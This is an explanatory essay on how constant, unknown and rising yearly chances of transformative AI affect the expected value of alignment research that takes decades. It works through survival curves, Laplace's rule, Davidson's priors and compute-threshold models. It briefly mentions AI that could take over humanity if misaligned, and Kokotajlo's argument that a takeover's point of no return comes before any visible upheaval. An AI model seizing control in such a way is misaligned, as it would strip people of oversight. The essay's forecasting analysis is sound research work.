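# Constant and rising yearly chances of transformative AI, and what they imply for research that takes decades

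## Hazard rates, survival probabilities and research that takes decades

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Some of this work is useful within months, but some is closer to basic science. For example, a mathematical theory of what an agent is might take ten or twenty years to yield anything an engineer could use. If the systems that researchers hoped to make safe arrive before the research matures, much of its value is lost.

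How much slow research loses in this way depends on how the chance of transformative AI arriving is spread over the years. In one simple model, the chance is the same every year. In another, it rises because developers train AI with more computation and better algorithms each year. The two models can give similar chances for the next few years but very different ones for the 2040s.

Transformative AI here means AI capable enough to change civilization, and plans made before it arrives are likely to go wrong afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord chose this threshold for planning in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he called this threshold "the deadline for alignment".

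Two imaginary alignment programs both start at the end of 2026. The ten-year program's maturity date, when it first yields usable results, is the end of 2036. The twenty-year program matures at the end of 2046. In this example, both are sure to succeed if they get the time, so the only risk is that transformative AI comes first.

Some real research agendas have horizons like these, although their stated durations are loose. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, bet strongly that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years. He worried that the field might not have that long, since he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

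In *The Plan*, written in the early 2020s, John Wentworth proposed to clear up basic confusions about what agents are and then build an AI that correctly learns human values. His median estimate at the time was that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was ten to fifteen years away, and he gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time. These estimates are consistent only if he expected the plan to take about a decade, or not much more.

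A stranger candidate for a twenty-year horizon is to enhance human cognition, for example by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization, reported in its strategy update (MIRI (2024)) that two of its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, favored this approach and thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. If the enhancement were genetic, those people would need about twenty years just to grow up.

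A long research program can make sense to someone who expects AI to develop slowly. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that AI posing existential risks was realistically still multiple decades away. That would leave time for theory, though Kosoy added that a solution in five years would be better than one in ten, and one in ten better than one in twenty.

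Researchers have responded to the uncertainty in different ways. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers only measures that developers can build into current AI development. It leaves out foundational work that "could take many years to bear fruit", though it acknowledges that such work might bring greater safety benefits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a safer design for advanced AI, recommends running short-term and long-term projects in parallel, so that the best result to date is ready at any time. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen complains that people working on existential risk already lean too far towards plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. To choose among these positions, a funder needs to estimate how much a longer wait reduces the value of research.

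### From yearly chances to a survival probability

Statisticians use hazard rates to study deaths and machine failures, and the same tool suits this problem. Here the hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. For deaths, the hazard rate at 95 is the chance that a person who has reached 95 dies within the year. That chance is large, even though most people die earlier and a newborn therefore has only a small chance of dying at exactly 95.

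The survival probability, S(T), is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year T. (The term comes from medicine and does not refer to humanity's survival.) Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of arrival is 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% in the third.

| Year | Chance of arrival, given none before | Chance that the year begins without arrival | Chance of arrival in that year, seen from today | S at the end of the year |
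|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% | 18% | 72% |
| 3 | 30% | 72% | 21.6% | 50.4% |

The chance that transformative AI arrives within three years is 49.6%, not the 60% that comes from adding the yearly chances. The 20% applies only in the 90% of cases in which the second year begins without transformative AI, and the 30% only in the 72% in which the third year does. Added the same way, four years at 30% would give 120%, which is impossible for a probability. The numbers in the fourth column can be added because each already accounts for the chance of an earlier arrival.

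Multiplying year by year is enough for a table. To get a formula that works when the hazard rate changes continuously, cut time into slices of length Δ, each a small fraction of a year. In a slice that begins at time t, the chance of arrival, given none so far, is about h(t)Δ. So the chance of getting through the slice is 1 − h(t)Δ, and

S(t + Δ) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δ).

Over the slice, then, survival falls by h(t) × S(t) × Δ. As the slices shrink, this becomes a statement about the slope of the survival curve:

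dS/dt = −h(t) × S(t).

In words, survival drains away in proportion to the hazard rate and to how much survival is left. Dividing both sides by S(t) turns the left side into the slope of ln S(t), the natural logarithm of survival, which therefore falls at exactly the rate h(t). Today S(0) = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Adding up all the falls between now and year T gives

ln S(T) = −H(T), and so S(T) = exp(−H(T)).

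Here H(T) is the cumulative hazard, the integral of the hazard rate h(t) from now to year T.

Hazard rates, unlike yearly chances, add up over the years. If the hazard rate holds steady at h within a year, the chance of arrival during that year is 1 − exp(−h), which is slightly less than h. Yearly chances of 10%, 20% and 30% correspond to hazard rates of 0.105, 0.223 and 0.357. Those sum to 0.685, and exp(−0.685) is 0.504, as in the table. For chances of a few percent a year, the difference between the hazard rate and the yearly chance hardly matters.

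The cumulative hazard can go above 1 because it is not a probability. When it reaches about 0.69, the survival probability is one half, so that year is the median arrival date. At 1, survival is 37%, and at 2 it is about 14%.

### What a late maturity date costs

Calculating losses from survival probabilities requires an assumption about the value of results that come too late. The simplest starting point is to assume that a result keeps its full value if it matures before transformative AI arrives and is worth nothing if it matures afterwards. This is a pessimistic assumption for slow research. Ord wrote only that plans reaching fruition afterwards are likely to be "significantly disrupted", and Amodei stressed that progress in interpretability is not all-or-nothing. Unfinished work may be worth a good deal, in which case the true losses are smaller than this assumption implies.

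If a result has its full value when transformative AI has not arrived by year T, and no value otherwise, its expected value is the full value multiplied by S(T), the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by then. The implied discount is the share lost, 1 − S(T). Ord's essay for Forethought gives the example of a book, which needs about five years to have real impact, counting the time to plan, sell and write it and wait for readers. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so S(5) is about 0.8 and the implied discount is about 20%. He had once thought there was no longer time to write another book, but decided that he had overrated the argument.

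Discounts over different horizons are easier to compare as an average yearly discount, H(T)/T, where H(T) is the cumulative hazard over T years. This average works like a continuously compounded interest rate. For Ord's book, the cumulative hazard over the five years is −ln 0.8, or 0.223, which averages about 4.5% a year.

The average yearly discount is a poor guide to how much value a program loses through delay, though. If a program due in year T takes one year longer, its expected value shrinks by the fraction 1 − S(T+1)/S(T), which is the chance that transformative AI arrives during the extra year, given that it has not come before. In the three-year illustration, a program due at the end of the second year has a 72% chance of being in time. A one-year delay lowers that chance to 50.4%, a loss of 30%, although the average yearly discount up to the original date was only about 16%. With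 a constant hazard rate, every year of delay removes the same fraction of the expected value. With a rising one, each further year removes a larger fraction than any year before it, so overruns cause the largest proportional losses in the programs with the longest horizons.

For the two imaginary programs, suppose that S(10) is 60% and S(20) is 30%. The implied discounts are then 40% and 70%, and the average yearly discounts are 5.1% and 6.0%. The twenty-year program has to survive the same first decade as the ten-year program and then a second decade, which it survives with probability 0.3/0.6, or one half. A forecaster who is confident about S(10) may still have very little idea of S(20), because S(20) also depends on the hazard rate in the second decade.

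People can also change the hazard rate. MIRI had grown more pessimistic that technical alignment research would produce results in time unless policy gave the field more time. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project's forecasters, calls for roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to leave time for solving alignment. Either policy would lower h(t) for some years and raise the probability of survival at every later date. A forecast that assumes no slowdown therefore gives a lower S(T) than one that allows for the possibility.

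### Which arrival date counts

A hazard rate applies to a particular event, and forecasters who talk about "timelines" often mean different events. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Ord, speaking to Wiblin in July 2026, gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI. The ten-year program finishes nine years too late if the deadline is the Superhuman AI Researcher, but two years before Ord's median if the deadline is transformative AI.

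Some of that gap comes from disagreement about the pace of progress, and some from differences in definition. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the same forecasters gave separate medians for an "Automated Coder" and for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

There is also a lag between the arrival of a capable system and its effects on the world. Ord compared a superintelligence fresh out of a data center to a brilliant new graduate, who would need between six months and twenty years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years, and a 25% chance that this will take under three. Such a lag could last as long as the ten-year program itself.

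The deadline for alignment research, however, may come years before visible upheaval or the other usual milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers are about to build their own. It is already too late, even though nothing has happened to the economy yet. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might fade over several years, in which case any single date is a simplification.

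The date that matters for a research program is therefore the one after which its results can no longer help. The arrival of an automated AI researcher need not be that date, since such a system might take over the work and bring the maturity date forward. But the cutoff can also fall well before transformative AI, because developers need time to turn a theory into a working system. If they need L years, a program that matures in year T is in time only if transformative AI has not arrived by year T + L, and the relevant probability is S(T + L).

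In *The Plan*, Wentworth allowed 18 to 24 months to "slap something together" from the best understanding available, which could serve as an estimate of L. If L is two years, the ten-year program is in time only if transformative AI arrives after the end of 2038, which has about a 50% chance on Ord's median.

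## A fixed yearly chance of arrival, known and unknown

In the simplest forecast, transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, given that it has not arrived yet. If that chance is p, the probability of getting through one year without an arrival is 1 − p, and the probability of getting through T years is

S(T) = (1 − p)^T.

With a constant hazard rate h, the same curve is S(T) = exp(−hT). Statisticians call it exponential survival, and radioactive decay follows it too.

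The table applies the formula to four yearly chances, chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly chance of arrival | S(10) | S(20) | Years until arrival is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 34 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 7 |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 3 |

At 2% a year, both of the imaginary programs from the last section will probably finish in time, and the longer one is not much less likely to do so. At 10%, the ten-year program has about one chance in three of finishing in time, and the twenty-year program about one in eight. At 20%, the twenty-year program has almost no chance.

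Each figure for twenty years is the square of the figure for ten, because if there is no arrival in the first decade, the chance of one in the second is the same as it was in the first. More generally, if s years have passed without an arrival, the chance of getting through T more without one is S(s + T)/S(s) = exp(−hT). This doesn't depend on s, the time already waited. Statisticians call this property memorylessness.

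If the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is constant, each year of delay reduces a program's expected value by the same fraction. At 5% a year, a ten-year program that begins now has a 60% chance of finishing before it arrives. A program that begins at the end of 2031 will have the same 60% chance, provided that transformative AI has not arrived by then. The chance of reaching the end of 2031 without an arrival is 77%, so the postponed program's overall chance, as seen from today, is 46%.

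The same property makes the model hard to believe over long periods. If the yearly chance really were 20%, the chance of twenty years passing without an arrival would be about 1 in 87. Someone who lived through those years would be wiser to conclude that the yearly chance had never been that high than to put it at 20% again for the twenty-first year. But a forecaster can draw that conclusion only if they were unsure of the chance to begin with.

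### Two possible rates

Suppose, again for illustration, that the hazard rate is fixed but unknown. It is equally likely to be 2% (a slow world) or 20% (a fast world), both as continuous rates. The survival probability is then the average of two exponential curves:

S(T) = ½ exp(−0.02T) + ½ exp(−0.20T).

The chance that transformative AI has not arrived after ten years is 82% in the slow world and 14% in the fast one, which averages to 48%. After twenty years, the chances are 67% and 2%, which average to 34%.

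Averaging the two rates first and using a single rate of 11% understates the twenty-year program's chance of finishing in time by two thirds. The single rate gives survival of 33% over ten years and 11% over twenty.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used an imaginary button to show what is wrong with this kind of averaging. The button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone named Alex averages them and gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, so three silent presses in a row have a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. But Alex also believes there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so three silent presses must be at least 50% likely. To avoid this contradiction, Alex has to become more confident after each silent press that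 the button never makes a sound.

A forecaster of AI has to make the same correction. A quiet year, meaning one in which transformative AI does not arrive, is likely in the slow world and less likely in the fast one, so each quiet year is evidence for the lower rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the slow world after t quiet years is

w(t) = exp(−0.02t) / [exp(−0.02t) + exp(−0.20t)],

and the apparent hazard rate, the one the forecaster should use for the coming year, is 0.02 × w(t) + 0.20 × (1 − w(t)).

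| Quiet years so far | Probability of the slow world | Apparent hazard rate | S, rate unknown | S, single rate of 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 71% | 7.2% | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 86% | 4.6% | 48% | 33% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.5% | 34% | 11% |

The apparent hazard falls even though the true rate stays constant. Downey's *Hazard and Survival* gives a medical example in which tumors turn malignant at a rate of 1% a year in half of patients and 3% in the other half, for an average of 2%. If a patient's first year passes without malignancy, the odds that the patient is in the low-risk group rise from even to 99 to 97, and the chance of malignancy in the second year drops to 1.99%. The effect is small because the two rates are so close together. After twenty years, 68% of patients are still free of malignancy, compared with 67% if every patient's rate were 2%. The effect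 is much larger in the AI example because the fast rate is ten times the slow one.

When the rate is unknown, unlike when it is known, a program's odds of finishing in time depend on when it starts. A ten-year program has a 48% chance if it begins today and a 72% chance if it begins after ten years without transformative AI. Waiting still lowers the odds as seen from today, to 34%, because transformative AI may arrive during those ten years. With an unknown rate, an overrun also takes a smaller share of a longer program's expected value. One extra year reduces the expected value of the ten-year program by about 4.3% and that of the twenty-year program by about 2.4%.

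The slow world supplies 97% of the twenty-year program's chance of finishing in time. Raising the fast rate from 20% to 30% would lower S(20) only from 34.4% to 33.6%, while raising the slow rate from 2% to 4% would lower it to 23%. People who fund long research therefore need to know how likely the slow world is and how low its yearly chance of arrival would be. The exact rate in the fast world matters little to their decisions.

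Uncertainty about a fixed rate can only make the second decade look safer than the first. S(20) is the average of the squares of the possible ten-year survival figures, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. So S(20) must be at least S(10)², whatever rates a forecaster considers possible. The last section's example of 60% survival over ten years and 30% over twenty breaks this rule, because 60% squared is 36%. A forecaster who gives those two numbers cannot consistently believe that the yearly chance is fixed, even at an unknown level.

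### The same algebra in biology and economics

Researchers worked out the mathematics of unknown hazards for other purposes, such as explaining why people and animals often discount rewards steeply over short delays but only gently over long ones, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) discounts a promised reward by its survival probability, as the last section did with research results. A known, constant hazard then leads to exponential discounting. In 1998, Peter Sozou asked what happens when the hazard is constant but unknown.

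Sozou gave the hazard rate an exponential prior. A prior is a probability distribution that represents someone's beliefs before the evidence comes in, and in this one low rates are the most probable and higher rates progressively less so. If the average rate under the prior is k, the expected survival is

S(T) = ∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) × exp(−λT) dλ = 1/(1 + kT),

where λ runs over all possible hazard rates from zero upward. This is exactly the hyperbolic curve, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out in its review of the theory. The apparent hazard after T quiet years is k/(1 + kT), which is the same as 1/(1/k + T).

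With k at 11%, Sozou's curve gives survival of 48% over ten years and 31% over twenty, compared with 48% and 34% for the mixture of two worlds. A funder would reach much the same decision with either, even though Sozou's prior is a smooth slope and the mixture's is a pair of spikes. They differ more in the apparent hazard after twenty years without arrival, which is 3.4% on Sozou's curve and 2.5% in the mixture, because Sozou's prior puts some weight on intermediate rates.

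Economists faced this problem when valuing benefits that arrive centuries from now, such as a stable climate, without knowing future interest rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued for averaging the discount factors (the present value of a future dollar in each scenario) rather than the rates. The effective rate for a given date is then a weighted average of the possible rates. For later dates, more of the weight falls on the lowest rate, because compounding shrinks the discount factors for higher rates faster.

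The algebra is the same in the AI case, with hazard rates in place of interest rates, but the weights shift for a different reason. High interest rates get less weight because money discounted at them for centuries is worth very little today, while high hazard rates get less weight because transformative AI would probably have arrived already if one of them were the true rate.

Weitzman also showed that when each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under the current weights. In the AI example, the two rates each start 9 percentage points from their average, so their variance is 0.0081 and the apparent hazard initially falls by about 0.8 percentage points a year. After twenty years without transformative AI, almost all the weight is on the slow world, so the variance is small and the apparent hazard falls by less than a tenth of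 a point a year.

When the possible rates are close together, the effective rate can take centuries to decline. In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) took interest rates of 1% and 7%, each with a probability of one half. The effective rate for discounting back to the present was 3.96% for benefits one year away, 1.69% at a hundred years and 1.17% at four hundred. The gap between the rates in the AI example is three times as wide, so most of the decline happens within twenty years.

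Disagreement among experts can have the same effect as one person's uncertainty. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) drew on a survey of 2,160 economists and found that even if each believed in a constant discount rate, the spread of their opinions would make society's effective rate decline significantly over time. A funder who consults a panel of AI forecasters and thinks any of them might be right should average their survival curves. The averaged curve will have a falling hazard even if each forecaster believes in a fixed one.

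All of this depends on the unknown rate staying the same from year to year. Cropper and colleagues point out that if each year's rate is an independent draw from the same distribution, the effective rate is constant. In the AI example, suppose a coin toss at the start of each year decided whether that year's rate would be 2% or 20%. A year without transformative AI would then be no evidence about the next year's rate. Survival would be 35% over ten years and 12% over twenty, about the same as with a known yearly chance of 10%.

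Uncertainty about AI is partly about lasting facts and partly about temporary conditions. How hard it is to build transformative AI is a lasting fact, and a long wait is evidence that it is hard. A recession or a chip shortage may change the chance of arrival for a year or two but not in the years after. Only uncertainty about lasting facts makes the apparent hazard fall, so a forecaster who treats all uncertainty as lasting will be too optimistic about slow research.

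### Laplace's rule

The 2% and 20% in the example were arbitrary, but a real forecast needs a prior with some justification. The classic proposal comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, beforehand, every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

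The same rule applies to something that has never happened. After n years of AI research without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Davidson, whose report forecast AGI, defined it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66. The chance of sixteen more failures is

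65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%, since nearly everything cancels. Laplace's rule therefore gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

The rule gives absurd results for the early years. In 1956, before any failures, it would have put the chance of AGI at 1/2 within the first year and 91% within the first ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years becomes 99%, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance however short it is.

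Laplace's prior leaves out what people already knew in 1956, that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once. This makes the record of failure the only reason for doubt. Davidson argued that a forecaster who starts far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after correcting for 64 failures.

He was also suspicious of a popular shortcut that follows from the rule, which is to expect something that has lasted Y years to last about another Y. His counterexample is a month-old building, which nobody should expect to come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer. The shortcut works better for something that has already outlasted everyone's expectations, because its age then matters more than any earlier belief about how long it would last.

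### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept Laplace's model of repeated trials with the same unknown chance of success, but let the forecaster choose the starting beliefs. The most important choice is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds, which Laplace's rule fixes at one half. The forecaster also chooses the number of virtual successes, which are imaginary successes counted before the real trials begin. The more there are, the less each real failure changes the forecast. The other choices are the start date, which determines how many failures there have been, and what counts as a trial. In the simplest version of the model, each calendar year is one trial.

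The update rule comes from counting real and imaginary trials together. Let f be the first-trial probability and v the number of virtual successes. For v successes to make up a fraction f of the imaginary trials, there must be v/f of those trials. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is the share of successes among all trials so far:

v / (v/f + n) = 1 / (1/f + n/v).

With one virtual success, this becomes 1/(1/f + n). Setting f to one half gives Laplace's 1/(n + 2). The formula has the same form as Sozou's apparent hazard, 1/(1/k + T), with the first-trial probability f in place of the average rate k and the number of failed trials n in place of the number of quiet years T.

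Using one virtual success makes the first-trial probability easy to interpret. If it is 1/N, there is a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Someone who chose a first-trial probability of 1/300 in 1956 would therefore have believed there was a 50% chance that AGI would take more than 299 years.

Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by looking at how far the forecast would move after a run of failures. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years go by without AGI. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which he thought far too large a change, since fifty failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/105, which he thought too small a change. He preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

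As the number of virtual successes grows without limit, failures stop affecting the forecast, and the model becomes the known fixed chance described at the start of this section. Davidson rejected that extreme, arguing that a yearly chance of 1/300 might be reasonable at first but not after 10,000 years of failed effort.

Choosing the first-trial probability was harder. Davidson compared AGI with several kinds of achievement. He listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time to completion of 75 years, and judged that it would be wrong to give AI research a very low chance of success within its first century. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance over a hundred years. A notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has roughly a 1/170 chance of being settled in a given year, but he found this comparison the least informative. He derived an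 upper limit of 1/130 from the rarity of inventions that transform work and society. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a 1956 start, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of sixteen failures in a row was

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

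or 95.8%. That left a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gave.

The result depends heavily on the first-trial probability. The chance by 2036 is 8.9% if that probability is 1/100 and 1.5% if it is 1/1000. The start date matters much less. With the central value of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the result only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because someone who never expected quick success learns little from a few decades of failure. Davidson got higher figures when he counted trials by researchers' work or computing power instead of calendar years. His overall central estimate, which combined all three, was 8%.

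Davidson made these forecasts in 2021 and deliberately based them on very little evidence. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since received only yearly reports on the resources going into AI research and on whether AGI existed yet. He meant the answer as a starting point, to be adjusted for everything else known about AI.

Without that adjustment, the calendar-year version is a poor guide for research funding today. Carried forward to the end of 2026 with the same inputs, it gives a 1 in 370 chance of AGI in 2027. The chance that AGI has still not arrived is then 97% after ten years and 95% after twenty, so a funder who relied on the rule would hardly discount late research. The rule gives a 1.3% chance of AGI within five years, while Ord put the chance of transformative AI over the same length of time at about 20%. Part of that gap may come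 from the different milestones, but most of it must come from evidence that the rule leaves out.

### Do failed years bring success closer?

This method counts the years from 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, which lowers the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The drop would have been the same if AI research had stood still. This is the most serious objection to treating years as independent trials, because research builds on itself and a year without AGI can still leave the field much closer to it.

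Independent trials are a fair model for only part of the history of the light bulb. When Thomas Edison's laboratory tested one plant fiber after another as a filament, each failure left the next test's chance of success about the same. But those tests came after most of a century of work on electricity and electric lighting. A thousand years of attempts in ancient Greece would have produced no bulb. Over the whole history of an invention, the chance of success starts near zero and grows as people develop the prerequisites.

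The difficulty remains when the chance is unknown. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, separates the true chance of success per trial, which is constant in the model, from the forecaster's estimate of it, which changes with the evidence. When each trial is a calendar year, every year without AGI lowers the estimate for the next, whatever researchers achieved in the meantime.

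Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic and gave three replies. The simplest was to move the start date to a time when success had become possible, perhaps 1966. He admitted that this was not fully satisfactory, because the real chance would have risen smoothly from zero instead of jumping.

He also built models in which AGI requires several separate breakthroughs, in some versions one after another. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low and rises for decades. But when he chose inputs that gave both kinds of model the same chance of AGI within a hundred years, their yearly chances after 20 to 50 years of research were within a factor of two of each other. They were this close because the forecaster does not know how many breakthroughs are still missing. After a few decades, only one might remain, so AGI could arrive the next year, much as in the model with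 independent trials.

The report's most general reply, in Appendix 12, is that a forecaster could adopt the model's probability for each year without believing in any trials. Davidson then argued that his result for 2036 depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the start, how much the failures so far should change that view, and how fast research inputs will grow. If those stay the same, he expected any reasonable curve to give an answer within a factor of two of his own, though he said the argument was not watertight. For example, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, a known fixed chance gives 5.2% by 2036, against 4.2% under his update rule.

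Davidson's point about the factor of two is a fair defense of a rough estimate made in 2021, but it is much less reassuring for someone planning research now. A factor of two hardly matters when the chance of arrival is small, since raising it from 4% to 8% only lowers survival from 96% to 92%. But raising it from 40% to 80% lowers survival from 60% to 20%, and a program that looked promising becomes unlikely to succeed. So even if Davidson is right, the shape of the curve matters a great deal to anyone who thinks transformative AI is fairly likely within the program's lifetime.

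As an exception to his argument, Davidson noted that a different model could give a very different answer if it treated 2020 to 2036 as a time when AGI was especially likely or unlikely. He thought singling out such a period would be unreasonable in his report, which ignored how capable AI systems were and how quickly they were improving. A forecaster who considers that evidence may have good reason to do so.

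## How growing compute and better algorithms become a yearly chance

Threshold models measure progress in effective compute instead of calendar years. Effective compute is the computation used to train AI, adjusted upward for better algorithms. In these models, transformative AI arrives when effective compute passes a certain level. The yearly chance comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about what that level is.

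Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute in the usual way, as training compute multiplied by a compute efficiency gain. If a new method lets developers reach a given level of capability with a tenth of the computation, the efficiency gain is 10, and a training run that uses the method counts as ten times its actual size. The two kinds of growth can be added when they are measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that each year developers use four times as much computation and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, which is one order of magnitude, with about 0.6 from computation and 0.4 from algorithms.

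Forecasters first based their thresholds on the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on the number of operations per second in a brain, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050. Nobody knows how efficiently AI can do what a brain does, so the threshold could be many orders of magnitude above or below any single estimate.

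### From a threshold to a hazard rate

The forecaster starts with a belief about how much effective compute transformative AI requires. Let G(x) be the probability that it requires more than x orders of magnitude above today's level, given that today's level is not enough. The forecaster also needs to project how effective compute will grow. Let x(t) be the orders of magnitude that developers have gained by year t. If transformative AI requires five more orders of magnitude and developers gain one a year, it arrives in five years.

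Transformative AI has not arrived by year T if the threshold is still further away than x(T). So

S(T) = G(x(T)).

A forecaster who knew both the threshold and the path would know the arrival date, and S(T) would drop from 1 to 0 on that day. Uncertainty about the threshold spreads the drop over many years.

To get the hazard rate, let r(x) be the hazard per order of magnitude: the chance, per order of magnitude gained, of crossing the threshold at x, given that it was not crossed before. Let g(t) be the orders of magnitude gained per year. In a short time Δ, effective compute moves forward by g(t)Δ orders of magnitude, and the chance that the threshold lies in that stretch is about r(x(t)) × g(t)Δ. Dividing by Δ gives

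h(t) = r(x(t)) × g(t).

The yearly hazard is the hazard per order of magnitude times the orders of magnitude gained per year. Adding it up over time gives a cumulative hazard H(T) that depends only on x(T), the total orders of magnitude gained by time T. The ten-year program therefore has the same chance of finishing in time whether growth is fast and then slow or slow and then fast, as long as the total gain by the end of 2036 is 4 orders of magnitude in both cases.

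The identity applies to a known path. A forecaster who is unsure of the path can average the survival curves for the possible paths, as with the unknown rates in the last section. But the path may depend on the threshold. Davidson pointed out that companies would spend $100 billion on a training run only if earlier spending had produced impressive results. Fast growth is then a sign that the threshold is near, and a forecaster who treats the path and the threshold as independent will miss that sign.

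### When the yearly chance rises

When effective compute grows exponentially at a steady pace, its growth rate g is constant. If the hazard per order of magnitude, r, is also constant, then so is the yearly hazard, and the model gives the same exponential survival as a fixed yearly chance. The yearly chance rises only if growth speeds up or if r increases as effective compute advances.

Measuring compute in orders of magnitude matters here. If every additional unit of computation had the same chance of producing transformative AI, the hazard would grow in proportion to the amount of computation, tenfold a year in the illustration above, and almost all of the probability would fall within a couple of years. Davidson considered a similar assumption for research labor, that each year of one researcher's work has the same chance of success. He rejected it because it implied a spike in the probability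 of AGI after a particular number of years, which seemed unreasonable for someone deeply unsure how hard AGI is. He preferred to give each 1% increase in research labor the same chance, partly because he thought successive 1% increases bring similar amounts of qualitative progress.

How r changes depends on the shape of the forecaster's belief. The table shows four illustrative beliefs, each with a median threshold about 5 orders of magnitude ahead.

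| Belief about the threshold | Hazard per order of magnitude today | After 4 more | After 8 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for each order of magnitude, but unknown | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Same chance for each order of magnitude, and known | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Anywhere in the next 10, all equally likely | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Normal (bell-shaped), centered 5 ahead, standard deviation 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

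If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, these are also the yearly hazard rates today, in four years and in eight. Under the first belief, the hazard falls because, as in the last section, each failure is evidence that the unknown chance is low. Under the normal belief, today's hazard is low because most of the probability is at higher levels of effective compute. It rises as effective compute enters the range where the forecaster expects the threshold to be.

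The second and third rows are easy to confuse. Davidson looked at a version of the third in which the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 10^21 to 10^41 operations of training compute. At the start, each of the 20 orders of magnitude has a 5% chance of containing the threshold. After ten have passed without AGI, only ten are left, and the chance for the next one is 10%. Spreading the probability evenly therefore produces a rising yearly chance, because the forecaster is sure that the threshold lies somewhere in the range.

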